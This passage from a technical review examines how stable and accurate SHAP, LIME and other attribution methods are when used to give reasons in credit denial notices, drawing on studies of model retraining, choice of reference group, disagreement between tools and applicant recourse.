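W = 12S / [m² (n³ − n)]

Here *m* is the number of rankings (100) and *n* is the number of features (79). *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each feature's total across the 100 rankings and the average total. *W* is 1 if every model ranks the features identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. *W* was 0.9775.

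The top of the list changed little across models. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four, and a two-month payment delay in the latest month ranked second in 93. The fourth-ranked feature varied more. It was the latest payment amount in 49 models, the latest bill in 39, the previous month's payment in 5, and other features in the remaining 7. In the middle of the list, one indicator of whether the customer had used revolving credit had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

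A W of 0.9775 is compatible with all this because W measures agreement across the whole list of 79 features. At that value, a typical feature can still rank about 3.4 places from its average, which matters a great deal if a notice has space for four reasons. Features that almost never apply also raise W. For example, only two of the 30,000 accounts had an eight-month delay in April 2005, and that feature ranked last in every model.

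In another respect, the rankings overstate how much the reasons shift. Lin and Wang split each month's repayment status into separate yes-or-no features, such as "two months late in September". A lender would normally give many of these the same reason code, so some of the changes in their order would not appear on a notice.

The more serious limitation is that these rankings describe the whole portfolio of accounts, while a notice has to explain one denial, so the rankings can stay the same while individual reasons change. Suppose the March model attributes 0.3 to utilization and 0.2 to late payments for one applicant, and the reverse for another. If the April model swaps the two applicants' figures, both features still total 0.5 and the portfolio ranking does not change, but each applicant has a new leading reason.

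### Where equally good models come from

Overlapping inputs are a common source of model multiplicity. When two inputs, such as card balances and utilization, rise and fall together almost perfectly, a model can put all the weight on either one or split it evenly between them. The choice barely changes the model's predictions but changes its attributions a lot.

Luck in past repayments is another source of variation. George, Needell and Ustun (2025) point out in *Observational Multiplicity* that developers want a model to predict probabilities but can train it only on outcomes. If a past borrower had a 20 percent risk of default, the data show only whether that borrower defaulted. With slightly different luck, the same borrowers would have had different outcomes, and the same training procedure would have produced a different model.

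A lender can't rerun its past loans to see what other outcomes might have occurred. George and colleagues suggest simulating those outcomes by drawing new ones for past borrowers from the model's own probabilities, retraining on them, and repeating the process to measure how much each person's predicted risk varies. They apply the method to predictions rather than reasons, but a lender could also compute attributions for the retrained models.

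### One applicant's reasons across retrained models

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) compared explanations person by person. For each dataset, they trained 500 neural networks that differed only in their random starting values, and another 500 that differed only in which single training record was left out. They drew 24 models at a time and compared each pair's top five features for the same applicant.

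On German Credit, two models with different starting values shared on average only 27 percent of their top five features, or between one and two. Two randomly chosen applicants explained by the same model shared 20 percent, so two models' explanations for the same applicant were only slightly more alike than one model's explanations for different applicants. Leaving out a single record changed the explanations less, but the overlap was still only about half. On the much larger Taiwanese dataset, the overlap was 76 percent with different starting values and 91 percent with one record left out.

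The German models also disagreed about the decisions. For 57 percent of test applicants, at least two of the 24 models made conflicting predictions, compared with 8 percent in the Taiwan data. The German models had only 800 training records, so their results depend heavily on chance. The German dataset is popular for testing, but few large lenders would train a model on so little data.

Black and colleagues used gradients, which measure how much the model's output changes when an input changes slightly. Unlike Shapley values, gradients don't involve comparing the applicant with anyone else, so these results may not hold for Shapley values.

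The closest match to a lender's problem is a 2022 study by Brunet, Anderson and Zemel, in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*. They computed Shapley values for 1,000 people in each dataset, including the Taiwanese data and Give Me Some Credit. One set of 100 models had identical settings and different seeds. Another consisted of the 36 best models from a search over 1,224, which included logistic regressions and two types of neural network. They reused the same background records and samples for every model, so the differences came from the models themselves. With 100 background records, the results for pairs of models were:

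| How the models differed | Dataset | Top three features disagreed | A top-three feature changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only | Taiwanese cards | 51.1% | 2.3% |
| Seed only | Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 2.4% |
| Best 36 from the search | Taiwanese cards | 79.4% | 36.5% |
| Best 36 from the search | Give Me Some Credit | 59.9% | 11.1% |

It is worse for a reason to change direction than to change rank. A lender might tell an applicant that having several credit lines counted against them, when an equally good model would have counted it in their favor. Such reversals were rare when only the random seed changed and much more common when the lender could have chosen a different type of model or different settings.

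Decisions changed much less often than reasons. With the cutoff set to accept half of the applicants, two models gave different decisions in 4 to 13 percent of cases across all the experiments. A lender also could not reliably spot unstable reasons by looking for unstable predictions. On the Taiwanese data, the size of the difference between the models' risk estimates for a person had practically no correlation with how much their reasons differed.

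These figures, too, include people whom a lender would approve and features that count in the person's favor. They also treat every swap between related inputs as a disagreement. For example, replacing last month's repayment status with that of the month before counts, although both would probably appear on a notice as late payments. Disagreement between actual notices would likely be lower, but Brunet and colleagues did not group related inputs, so it's hard to say by how much.

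### Are boosted trees steadier?

Neither of these studies included boosted trees, which lenders with machine-learning models often use. Thackshanaramana compared tree models with one another and with logistic regression on 24 datasets from many fields, using only cases in which all the models made the same prediction. The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the features identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.73 between XGBoost and LightGBM, two similar boosting programs, and 0.43 between XGBoost and logistic regression. Across all pairs of models, the top three features differed by at least one in 77 percent of comparisons.

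In a separate test, XGBoost models with different seeds agreed perfectly, and Thackshanaramana concluded that random variation in training explains none of the disagreement. That conclusion is probably too strong, because XGBoost by default uses every record and every input for each tree, so a new seed may produce the same model.

*Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) gives a better test, though on genetic data. Each tree used a random 80 percent of the records and of the inputs, and the resulting models did differ in accuracy. Yet in 99 of 100 splits of the data, the SHAP explanations of 100 retrained models were similar enough to form a single group. However, the grouping depended on overall similarity, so it could hide a change in the top three, as distance did for reruns.

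Hwang and colleagues also retrained tree models on credit data, keeping the explainer's seed fixed. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than a new background sample did on German Credit, but less on Give Me Some Credit. So when a lender with plenty of data updates its model and the reasons change, most of the change may be sampling noise.

There still seems to be no published figure for how often a declined applicant's main reasons change when a lender retrains a boosted-tree credit model on newer data. Most of these experiments changed a random seed but kept the same data. Real retraining adds new borrowers and new economic conditions, so it would probably change the reasons more. Some of that change would be welcome, because a faithful explanation has to change if, for example, the April model relies more on credit history than the March model did.

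### Applicants with almost identical files

For small differences between applicants, much of the research builds on a measure that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018. It takes an applicant's record *x*, looks at nearby records *x′*, and finds the largest ratio between the change in the explanation φ and the change in the record:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Suppose two applicants each have a $10,000 card limit and owe amounts that differ by $20, so their utilization differs by 0.002. If utilization's contribution to the score differs by 0.01, the ratio of the second difference to the first is 5. The ratio can be much higher for tree models, because their output jumps at each split. If the two applicants fall on opposite sides of a split and the contribution differs by 0.1, the ratio is 50. If they owe amounts that differ by only $2, it is 500. The ratio therefore has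 no upper limit for a tree model, and a very high value may mean only that the applicant is next to a split.

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, propose a score that is easier to interpret. They make 20 slightly altered copies of each record, compute exact SHAP values for each copy, and measure the average change as a share of the original explanation, with more weight on the top features. A score of 1 means the explanation did not change, and 0 means the change was at least as large as the original explanation.

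The study tested four tree models on 100 applicants from the German data, adding random noise of about 3 percent to the numerical inputs. The random forest and CatBoost (a boosting program) both scored 0.97, LightGBM 0.93 and XGBoost 0.89. So for applicants with nearly the same file, the contributions typically changed by about 3 to 11 percent.

That result offers limited reassurance because the score, like distance, can miss a change in the reasons. The swap between short credit history and recent applications would still score 0.99. The test was also fairly mild. Thirteen of the 20 inputs in the German data are categories, such as the type of employment, and Văduva and colleagues left those unchanged.

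A high score can also reflect a model that responds only weakly to its inputs. The random forest had the steadiest explanations on the German data, but it was worse than the boosted models at picking out bad risks. A lender that chose its model by this score alone might lose some accuracy.

### When defaults are rare

Most borrowers repay, so credit models have to learn to predict default from relatively few examples. In a study of UK mortgages, Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan found that LIME and SHAP explanations became less stable as defaults became rarer in the data. Hwang and colleagues' results on two credit datasets fit that pattern. The transformer's leading feature was much less stable on Give Me Some Credit, where 6.7 percent of borrowers became delinquent, than on German Credit, where 30 percent were bad risks. But the datasets also differ in size, features and other ways, so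 this comparison can't show that rare defaults were the cause.

Developers often deal with rare defaults by rebalancing the training data. A popular method, SMOTE, creates artificial defaulters by blending the records of real ones. Văduva and colleagues found that SMOTE usually didn't make the explanations steadier, as it should have if scarcity were the whole problem. On the German data, it slightly lowered the stability score for three of the four models and slightly raised it for XGBoost. On employee turnover data, where only 16 percent of employees left, LightGBM's score fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and the random forest's from 0.94 to 0.77, even though both models got better at identifying the people who left.

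## Do the reasons depend on whom the applicant is compared with and which method is used?

A lender can change an applicant's leading reason for denial by choosing a different comparison group, while the model and the applicant's file stay the same and the calculation is exact. This can happen even on a scorecard, where the lender needs no attribution software and the calculation involves no randomness.

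### One scorecard, three benchmarks

Compared with people who narrowly passed, the scorecard applicant in the earlier example fell furthest behind on length of history and utilization. The table adds invented figures for two other benchmarks: the average for all applicants (Regulation B's other example) and the maximum points for each factor.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Maximum | Shortfall from those just above the cutoff | Shortfall from all applicants | Shortfall from the maximum |
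|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 55 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 20 |
| Utilization | 25 | 33 | 60 | 7 | 8 | 35 |
| Length of history | 20 | 26 | 45 | 10 | 6 | 25 |
| Inquiries | 15 | 18 | 20 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Each benchmark gives a different leading reason. When the applicant is compared with all applicants, payment history comes first, and length of history no longer appears in a notice that lists two reasons.

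The reversal happens because people who narrowly pass also have flawed payment records, averaging 46 points against 55 for all applicants. In this example, they make up for it with longer credit histories. On payment history, an applicant with late payments doesn't look much worse than people who narrowly pass, but looks a lot worse than the typical applicant.

Comparing applicants with the maximum favors factors on which most people fall well short, such as utilization here. According to FinRegLab, one practical advantage is that the lender doesn't have to adjust the maximum when the cutoff moves. The group just above the cutoff changes with the cutoff, so a lender that tightened its standards in a recession could start giving different reasons for the same file.

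Lenders with machine-learning models face the same choice of comparison group, and may make it without realizing it by keeping their software's default. In its 2026 framework, FinRegLab reports that many SHAP tools use a random sample of the development data as the reference by default. Many lenders replace it with approved applicants, since the notice has to explain a denial, while others use everyone who applied.

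### Two groups of people who narrowly passed

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often the comparison group changes the leading reason for a boosted-tree model. They used simulated credit files so they could write the formula for each person's true risk of default, which nobody knows for real borrowers. In each of five repetitions, they trained an XGBoost model, set a cutoff that declined the riskiest 20 percent, and explained the scores of 400 declined applicants. They grouped the inputs into six factors and computed exact Shapley values for each.

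Both comparison groups came from applicants who narrowly passed, with an estimated risk no more than 0.3 log-odds below the cutoff. For each declined applicant, the software drew one group of 50 at random and formed the other from the 50 whose files most resembled the declined applicant's. It measured resemblance by how often two files reached the same endpoints in the model's trees.

With the random group as the reference, the XGBoost model and the true risk formula had the same leading factor for 93.2 percent of declined applicants. Switching to the group with similar files had a much larger effect:

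| What changed | Applicants whose leading factor changed |
|---|---|
| The XGBoost model instead of the true formula | 6.8% |
| LightGBM instead of XGBoost | 3–5% |
| CatBoost instead of XGBoost | 4–6% |
| Similar applicants instead of random ones as the reference | 32% |

The first three rows keep the reference records fixed, but a lender changing its model normally wouldn't. About 13 percent of the people who narrowly passed under XGBoost would have failed under LightGBM, and 18 to 22 percent under CatBoost. So a new model can also change the reasons indirectly, by changing who counts as having narrowly passed.

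Some of the 32 percent may be due to chance, because one of the two groups was a random draw. Sudjianto and Burakov don't report how often two random draws of 50 people would give different leading factors. They also built strong interactions into the simulated data, and real data may have weaker ones. However, both groups were people who narrowly passed, and a comparison with all applicants could change the reasons even more. The 32 percent is good evidence that the choice of reference group can matter a great deal, but it isn't an estimate for any real lender. Sudjianto and Burakov also use real home-equity credit data, but they report those results for only one kind of reference group.

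The most common change was from delinquency to revolving credit, which happened for 11 percent of applicants. The opposite change happened for 5 percent. People with files similar to a delinquent applicant's have usually paid late too, so the difference in delinquency shrinks and other differences stand out.

### An applicant with two leading reasons

The earlier example of an applicant whose leading factor moved from delinquency to revolving credit comes from this simulation. Sudjianto and Burakov selected it because the change was the largest of its kind. The applicant has an account more than 90 days past due, missed a payment a month ago, and uses 53 percent of a $30,809 card limit. The contributions to the score gap, in log-odds, are:

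| Factor | Compared with random people who narrowly passed | Compared with similar people who narrowly passed |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| File age | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Credit seeking | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment debt | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53 percent of its credit on average, so utilization hardly distinguished the applicant from that group, but only 54 percent of its members had any delinquency. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, and that group used just 27 percent of its credit on average, so revolving credit became the leading factor.

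Neither reason is false, because both factors raise the applicant's risk. Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true formula, so they could calculate how much each factor adds given the rest of the file. Delinquency adds 2.01 to the log-odds of default and revolving credit adds 1.05. The two attributions differ because each is based on a comparison with different people.

The second reason is more troubling. It would be file age if the applicant were compared with the random group, even though the applicant's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The simulated formula treats a newer file as less risky when utilization is high, and the random group's oldest accounts averaged under seven years old. A notice that said only "length of credit history" would accurately name a factor in the score, but the applicant would probably think their history was too short. File age contributes nothing when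 the applicant is compared with similar people.

Sudjianto has written two companion manuscripts on choosing passing references, one for boosted trees and one for neural networks. Both were still working papers in September 2026, so the simulation is the main evidence for now.

### When methods disagree about the same prediction

A lender also has to choose an explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted toward or against a loan denial.

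Almost all interviewees thought comparing the raw numbers from different methods made no sense. They looked instead at the top features, their order and the direction of their effects, so Krishna and colleagues based their measures of agreement on those. Suppose one method's top three features are overdue payments, utilization and credit history, and another's are utilization, overdue payments and recent applications. "Feature agreement" is two-thirds, because the lists share two of three features. "Rank agreement" is zero, because no feature has the same position in both. Other measures also require the direction to match, or compare the order of a chosen set of features.

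The team then applied six methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, to several models, using datasets that included German Credit. Where a method relied on random samples, they used enough for the results to stabilize, or far more than earlier work recommended, so chance variation between runs probably explains little of the disagreement. Disagreement between methods was greater on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on a criminal justice dataset with seven. On both datasets, it was at least as great for a neural network as for logistic regression.

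Two of the four gradient-based methods measure only how steeply the output changes near the applicant, while the other two also multiply by the size of the input or its distance from a reference. The methods within each pair agreed closely, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This makes sense, because a model can be very sensitive to utilization even if the applicant's utilization is ordinary. The first pair would then rank utilization highly, while integrated gradients with an average applicant as the reference would attribute almost nothing to it. The second kind of answer is more relevant to a denial notice, because the lender has to explain why this applicant scored worse than others.

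In a follow-up survey, the team showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86 percent of responses, the practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favorite method, or did not know how to settle the conflict.

### Nine tools and 3,000 rejected applicants

The most relevant test for lenders is in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Unlike most researchers who used public datasets, Blattner and colleagues explained only rejections. They used records from one of the three large US credit bureaus on people who applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012.

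The researchers trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on 44 inputs, and an XGBoost model and a larger neural network on 652. They then drew 3,000 applicants whose default risk, as estimated by XGBoost, was above 10 percent. Nine tools, five from technology companies and four open-source, each listed four drivers of every rejection. Six of the tools used SHAP and three used LIME. Four of the SHAP tools ranked only the contributions that raised the applicant's risk, while the other two ranked contributions by absolute size.

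The table shows the average number of drivers, out of four, that two tools had in common. "Same type" means the drivers fell into the same one of 14 categories, such as credit utilization or severe delinquency.

| Tools compared | Logistic regression, same input | Logistic regression, same type | Complex models, same input | Complex models, same type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, risk-raising contributions only | 2.38 | 2.71 | 1.79 | 2.25 |
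| All SHAP tools | 2.40 | 2.75 | 1.29 | 1.80 |
| LIME tools | 1.14 | 2.64 | 0.31 | 1.51 |

Even two SHAP tools that ranked contributions the same way shared fewer than two of four drivers on the complex models. The tools reflected each company's own choices. For example, one company considered only numerical inputs whose effect always runs in one direction, and that alone could produce different lists.

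Changing the model had a larger effect than changing the tool. The same SHAP tools, ranking only risk-raising contributions, produced lists for XGBoost and the larger neural network that shared an average of 1.2 out of four drivers, or 30 percent. Both lists may be correct, since two models can reject the same person for different reasons.

To test whether some tools were wrong, Blattner and colleagues looked for another applicant who closely matched the rejected one on the four named drivers. If those drivers explain the rejection, the model should usually reject the other applicant too. The complex models approved only 4 percent of the matches when the drivers came from SHAP tools that ranked risk-raising contributions. They approved 28 percent when the drivers came from LIME tools, not much better than the 33 percent for four inputs chosen at random. In a second test, the researchers changed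 the four drivers in ways meant to favor the applicant. This lowered the estimated risk by an average of 4 percentage points for the better SHAP tools, but raised it by 1 point for LIME.

Much of the disagreement between SHAP and LIME on complex models therefore seems to come from LIME's errors. LIME did much better on logistic regression, which is consistent with its use of a linear approximation. LIME also resembles an older practice that FinRegLab advises against, in which a lender fits a simple "proxy" model to a complex model's predictions and explains the proxy rather than the original.

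Ranking factors by the absolute size of their contributions also caused errors, because it can pick out factors that helped the applicant. For one SHAP tool that ranked factors this way, the model approved 24 percent of the matches. A lender can avoid the problem by ignoring negative contributions.

The companies also had to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year, which is a different task from identifying what drove the rejection. On the XGBoost model, a company's lists for the two tasks typically had one input in common, and for 37 percent of applicants they had none. Two companies' proposed changes had no inputs in common for 88 percent of applicants. The changes also often failed, getting an average of 36 percent of applicants below the 10 percent cutoff. The tool that succeeded for 98 percent proposed an average of 235 changes per person.

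The bureau required the study team to hide the names of some inputs, so the tools could not produce the reason codes that applicants would see. The true reasons were also unknown, so the tests could show that one tool did better than another but not that its four drivers were correct.

### Near-duplicate inputs

Blattner and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement between good tools on complex models disappears when related inputs are grouped. For example, a complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. If one tool lists the first and another lists the second, the applicant would probably see the same reason.

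Their figures support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. For the better SHAP tools, grouping inputs into 14 types raised the overlap from 1.79 to 2.25 of the four drivers, so 1.75 still differed. Grouping inputs only by loan product raised it to 3.10, but that scheme had just four categories, such as "mortgage" and "credit card", which are too broad for a notice and would produce a lot of overlap by chance. Near-duplicates probably explain some of the disagreement, but not most of it.

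Correlated inputs are a problem because an attribution has to divide their shared effect among them. As in the earlier example of reason codes, utilization can replace late payments as the top reason just because the model has several inputs for late payments.

The method determines how much of the result is attributed to each input. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two inputs that record the same delinquency. If a method measures what each input adds once all the others are known, both get zero because either one makes the other redundant. If it instead averages what each adds over the two orders in which they can be introduced, each gets half of their combined effect.

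Two versions of SHAP can also treat correlated inputs differently. Suppose a model uses utilization and ignores card balances, the two always rise and fall together, and the applicant's score is 0.4 worse than the average. The "interventional" version replaces each input independently of the others, so it gives utilization the full 0.4 and balances nothing. The "observational" version fills in missing inputs with values that usually accompany the known ones. The balance then predicts the score as well as utilization does, so each gets 0.2.

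Both answers are correct for what they measure. The observational version measures how informative each input is about the score, and the interventional version measures what the model uses. A notice has to name factors that the lender scored, so the interventional version is safer for this purpose. FinRegLab reports that lenders often use it for XGBoost models.

FinRegLab reports that some lenders have also begun using Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for grouped inputs. The software considers only orders in which it switches all the inputs in a group before moving to the next group. The inputs' values then always add up to the group's own Shapley value, which ordinary Shapley values don't guarantee. The lender still has to choose the groups, and FinRegLab warns that correlation alone doesn't justify combining two inputs into one reason.

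Grouping related measures can't remove disagreements that come from changing whom the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov had already combined balances, limits and utilization into one factor and all the late-payment measures into another, and the leading factor still changed for 32 percent of applicants. To make the two notices agree for the applicant with the 90-day delinquency, a lender would have to put late payments and card use under the same reason code, which would be too vague to tell the applicant much.

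## Can a stable reason still be inaccurate or unhelpful?

A lender that listed "late payments" on every notice would give perfectly stable reasons, but they would often be false. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) note in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation method is least sensitive to small changes in the input when it returns the same explanation for everybody. The k-means backgrounds that gave steady but different top reasons are a milder case of this problem. Stability and accuracy can also improve together, up to a point. When Yeh and colleagues sparingly averaged explanations over slightly altered copies of the same input, the explanations usually became both steadier and closer to the model's behavior.

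*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a subtler problem in a model that predicts heart disease. Among the 50 people most similar to one patient, the SHAP values for age rose with age in a steady pattern. When the researchers raised the patient's age and changed nothing else, the predicted risk fell, although a doctor would naturally conclude from the pattern that it would rise. The software had calculated the SHAP values correctly, but a prediction depends on the SHAP values of all the features, and changing age can also change the values of the others. Someone reading an attribution of a credit score could make the same mistake about utilization.

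### What an accurate reason claims

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did, but Shanklin and colleagues argue that this definition is incomplete. A notice that lists overdue payments and utilization could mean any of three things, each of which needs a different test: that these two factors alone would have been enough for a denial, that the applicant would have passed without them, or that they account for the largest shares of the shortfall.

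Shanklin and colleagues prove that the tests can conflict with an invented model that has four factors, here called A, B, C and D. The score in favor of denial is 20 with the applicant's values. They compare three explanations, each with a different pair of leading factors, on three established tests:

- Infidelity, which Yeh and colleagues introduced, checks the numbers in the attribution. In this example, the tester resets one factor at a time to its reference value, compares the change in the score with the change the attribution predicts, and averages the squared errors.
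- Sufficiency keeps only the two leading factors and measures how much of the score disappears.
- Comprehensiveness resets the two leading factors and measures how much of the score disappears.

| Leading factors | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

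Each explanation does better on one test. Resetting A alone removes 12 of the 20 points, while resetting C alone removes 2 and resetting D alone removes 1. C and D look unimportant when reset separately because either can largely substitute for the other, but resetting both removes 19 points.

Each test already measures its own quantity exactly, so more careful measurement wouldn't end the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone evaluating an explanation has to justify their choice of test by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the Wells Fargo procedure, whose ranking of factors implies its own test. In effect, the procedure selects the notice whose factors best track the applicant's log-odds as the software resets one group of factors after another. Whether this is the right test for a denial notice depends on what a notice is meant to do under credit law.

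### What the legal setting settles

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the purpose of a denial notice narrows the choice of reference. A notice explains why a lender denied an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with someone who met the standard for approval, as in one of Regulation B's two example methods. Comparing applicants with someone who barely passed also tells them more about where they fell short than comparing them with an ideal borrower. On this view, the reference record in the Wells Fargo demonstration, with an estimated risk of 1.6 percent, was too far below the 25 percent cutoff.

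This is a good argument, but the law doesn't require lenders to follow it, because Regulation B's other example uses the average of all applicants. It also still allows very different reasons, since the leading factor often changed depending on which of Sudjianto and Burakov's two groups of people who had narrowly passed was used for comparison.

The legal setting doesn't determine how to divide an effect that two factors produce together. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilization add a combined 4 to the log-odds of default, but only when an applicant has both. Delinquency adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file.

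| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if the applicant corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A two-reason notice based on Shapley values lists delinquency and inquiries, although correcting either of the other two factors would lower the risk more. Suppose the applicant's risk is 3.5 above the cutoff. Paying down the cards would be enough for approval and clearing the delinquency would not, but the notice doesn't mention the cards. If the credit bureau had recorded the card balances wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check them.

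The lender could instead rank factors by how much correcting each one alone would help. That works here but fails in another case Shanklin and colleagues describe, where the model adds a penalty if either of two factors is bad. Suppose the penalty is 4, and the applicant has both a short history and high utilization. Correcting only one changes nothing, so both factors score zero, and the notice leaves out the largest penalty in the file. Shapley values would give each factor 2.

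Regulation B doesn't specify how much of a joint effect counts toward each factor, so it can't be used to choose between these rankings. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a replacement rule, but they argue that a lender using Shapley values needs to explain why an even division of joint effects should determine the reasons given to the applicant. A stability test can't settle the choice, because each ranking stays the same on every run.

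### Hidden assumptions about what applicants can do

Even an accurate reason may be little help to someone who wants to apply again. The list of reasons given in the United States and the counterfactual, which describes a change that would have led to approval, both pick out a few features and leave out the rest. According to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), an ideal counterfactual changes the person's recorded values as little as possible. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) find four assumptions behind the belief that picking out a few features in these ways helps applicants.

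One assumption is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a model uses income and length of employment, and a lender tells an applicant that their income is too low. The applicant finds a better-paid job, which resets their length of employment to zero, and the lender denies the loan again. If the applicant had waited for a raise, both features would have improved, and a smaller increase in income might have been enough. The lender gave a true reason, but the applicant also needed to know that changing jobs could count against them.

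Another assumption is that the lender's data can show which changes are comparable. To find the smallest change, software has to put dollars and years on a common scale, usually one based on the spread of values in the training data. With one lender's data, a year on the job might count the same as $5,000 of income, and with another's, $10,000. Neither figure reflects how much money, time or effort a particular applicant would need to make the change.

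Explanations also don't account for the rest of the applicant's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to stay in their current one just to lengthen their employment record.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model will stay the same, that increasing a favorable factor always helps, and that the only outcomes are approval and denial. An applicant may need a year to follow the advice, and by then the lender may have retrained the model. Barocas and colleagues mention the 2017 paper's proposal that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that someone who makes the change gets the loan even if the model is different. A model might also score people with two to four years in a job higher than people with five or more, so an applicant could overshoot. And the change needed for a loan at a high interest rate may be very different from the change needed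 for a low rate.

A lender could tailor its advice by learning more about each applicant's health, family and plans, but Barocas and colleagues consider this a serious threat to privacy. The lender could also offer many alternatives or let applicants try out changes online, but someone might be able to reconstruct the model from enough of these answers.

### How often the named features would help

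*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) measures how often a rejected applicant could get approved by changing a feature that an attribution names. A feature's responsiveness is the share of possible changes to it alone that would lead to approval. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is denied. Cutting the loans to two or zero would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

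The tests used three public datasets: German Credit, Give Me Some Credit and a set of home equity credit records from FICO. Cheon and colleagues excluded only changes that are plainly impossible, such as getting younger. For each rejected applicant, they took the four features with the highest SHAP scores, as a lender might for a notice. The figures are percentages of rejected applicants:

| Dataset and model | No change leads to approval | One feature is enough | Only a combination works | None of SHAP's four features is enough alone |
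|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home equity, logistic regression | 22.2 | 41.0 | 36.8 | 77.3 |
| Home equity, XGBoost | 53.1 | 25.3 | 21.6 | 82.3 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 7.4 | 74.2 | 18.3 | 100.0 |
| German Credit, XGBoost | 11.8 | 68.2 | 20.0 | 99.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6 | 72.4 | 12.0 | 46.8 |
| Give Me Some Credit, XGBoost | 11.5 | 76.0 | 12.5 | 43.3 |

The last column understates SHAP's performance, because no list could pass this test for someone who has to change several features or who can't get approved at all. A fairer measure counts only the people for whom changing one feature would have been enough. SHAP's list included such a feature for about 55 percent of them with the logistic regression on the home equity data, and for roughly three-quarters on Give Me Some Credit. On German Credit it did so for almost none of them, partly because applicants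 could change only 9 of the 36 features.

LIME usually did worse than SHAP. Removing unchangeable features from the SHAP lists helped only somewhat. For the home equity logistic regression, it reduced the share of lists with no responsive features from 77.3 to 70.3 percent.

The logistic regression results matter most for stability, because a lender can calculate each feature's contribution in an additive model without any randomness. The lists of reasons were still often unhelpful, because changing a feature that contributed heavily to a low score may not be enough for approval.

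The test does not count a feature as responsive if changing it would get the applicant only partway to approval, or if approval would also require changing another named feature. But it does count a feature even if the necessary change is unrealistic for that person, such as a very large rise in income.

Cheon and colleagues also examined how much, and in which direction, applicants would have to change a feature to be approved, using an XGBoost model and the original continuous values from the Give Me Some Credit dataset. SHAP ranked credit utilization among the top four features for 32.3 percent of rejected applicants, but it was responsive in only 10.7 percent of those cases. One applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at any level below 50.4 percent, or between 65.1 and 67.7 percent, so cutting utilization to 66 percent would have led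 to approval, but cutting it to 55 percent would not. Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could get approved by changing income alone only if it fell by at least $581.

An unconstrained XGBoost model learned to reward a lower income, at least for some people. Barocas and colleagues had thought it unrealistic that a real credit model would learn this or be allowed to. The one-direction limits that many lenders put on their models would prevent this behavior in both examples if they covered utilization and income. Those limits wouldn't help people for whom no single change is enough.

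### When useful advice has to change abruptly

Stability can conflict with usefulness. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models, no attribution method can both point every applicant toward a change that works and give similar explanations to similar applicants.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least $60,000 or owes less than $10,000, and applicants can realistically change only one of the two. Someone who earns $59,000 and owes $40,000 needs advice to raise their income, while someone who earns $30,000 and owes $11,000 needs advice to reduce their debt. Between these two there could be a series of applicants, each almost identical to the next and all close to approval by one route or the other. If the lender names one route per person, the advice has to switch from income to debt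 somewhere in the series, so two nearly identical applicants will get different advice.

The conflict doesn't arise for a linear model when the applicant simply wants approval. Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most of the more complex models used in practice, including decision trees and neural networks. When it does arise, they would prioritize advice that works. So when two similar applicants get different reasons, the method isn't always defective.

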